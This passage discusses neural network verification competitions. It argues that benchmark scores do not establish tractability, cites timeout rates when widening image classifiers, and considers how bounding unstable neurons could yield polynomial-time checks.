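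A high score on such benchmarks does not show that a class of networks is tractable, because tractability concerns how verification time grows with network size, and each benchmark covers a limited range of sizes. Participants also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and many tune their tools to them. The organisers list reducing this tuning as an idea for future editions.

The little evidence on how network size affects verification is mixed. In the test with 60,000 queries, widening one type of image classifier raised the share of timeouts from 6.6 to 14.3 percent when the permitted changes to the image were small. When the permitted changes were four times as large, widening made almost no difference.

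A stronger argument for tractability would need a limit on the work that remains after computing the bounds. For example, if a training method guaranteed that the number of unstable neurons grew at most logarithmically with the network's size, the 2^k bound would give a polynomial-time check for exact arithmetic. The competition results do not include the number of unstable neurons, so they cannot show whether any trained controllers come close to this.
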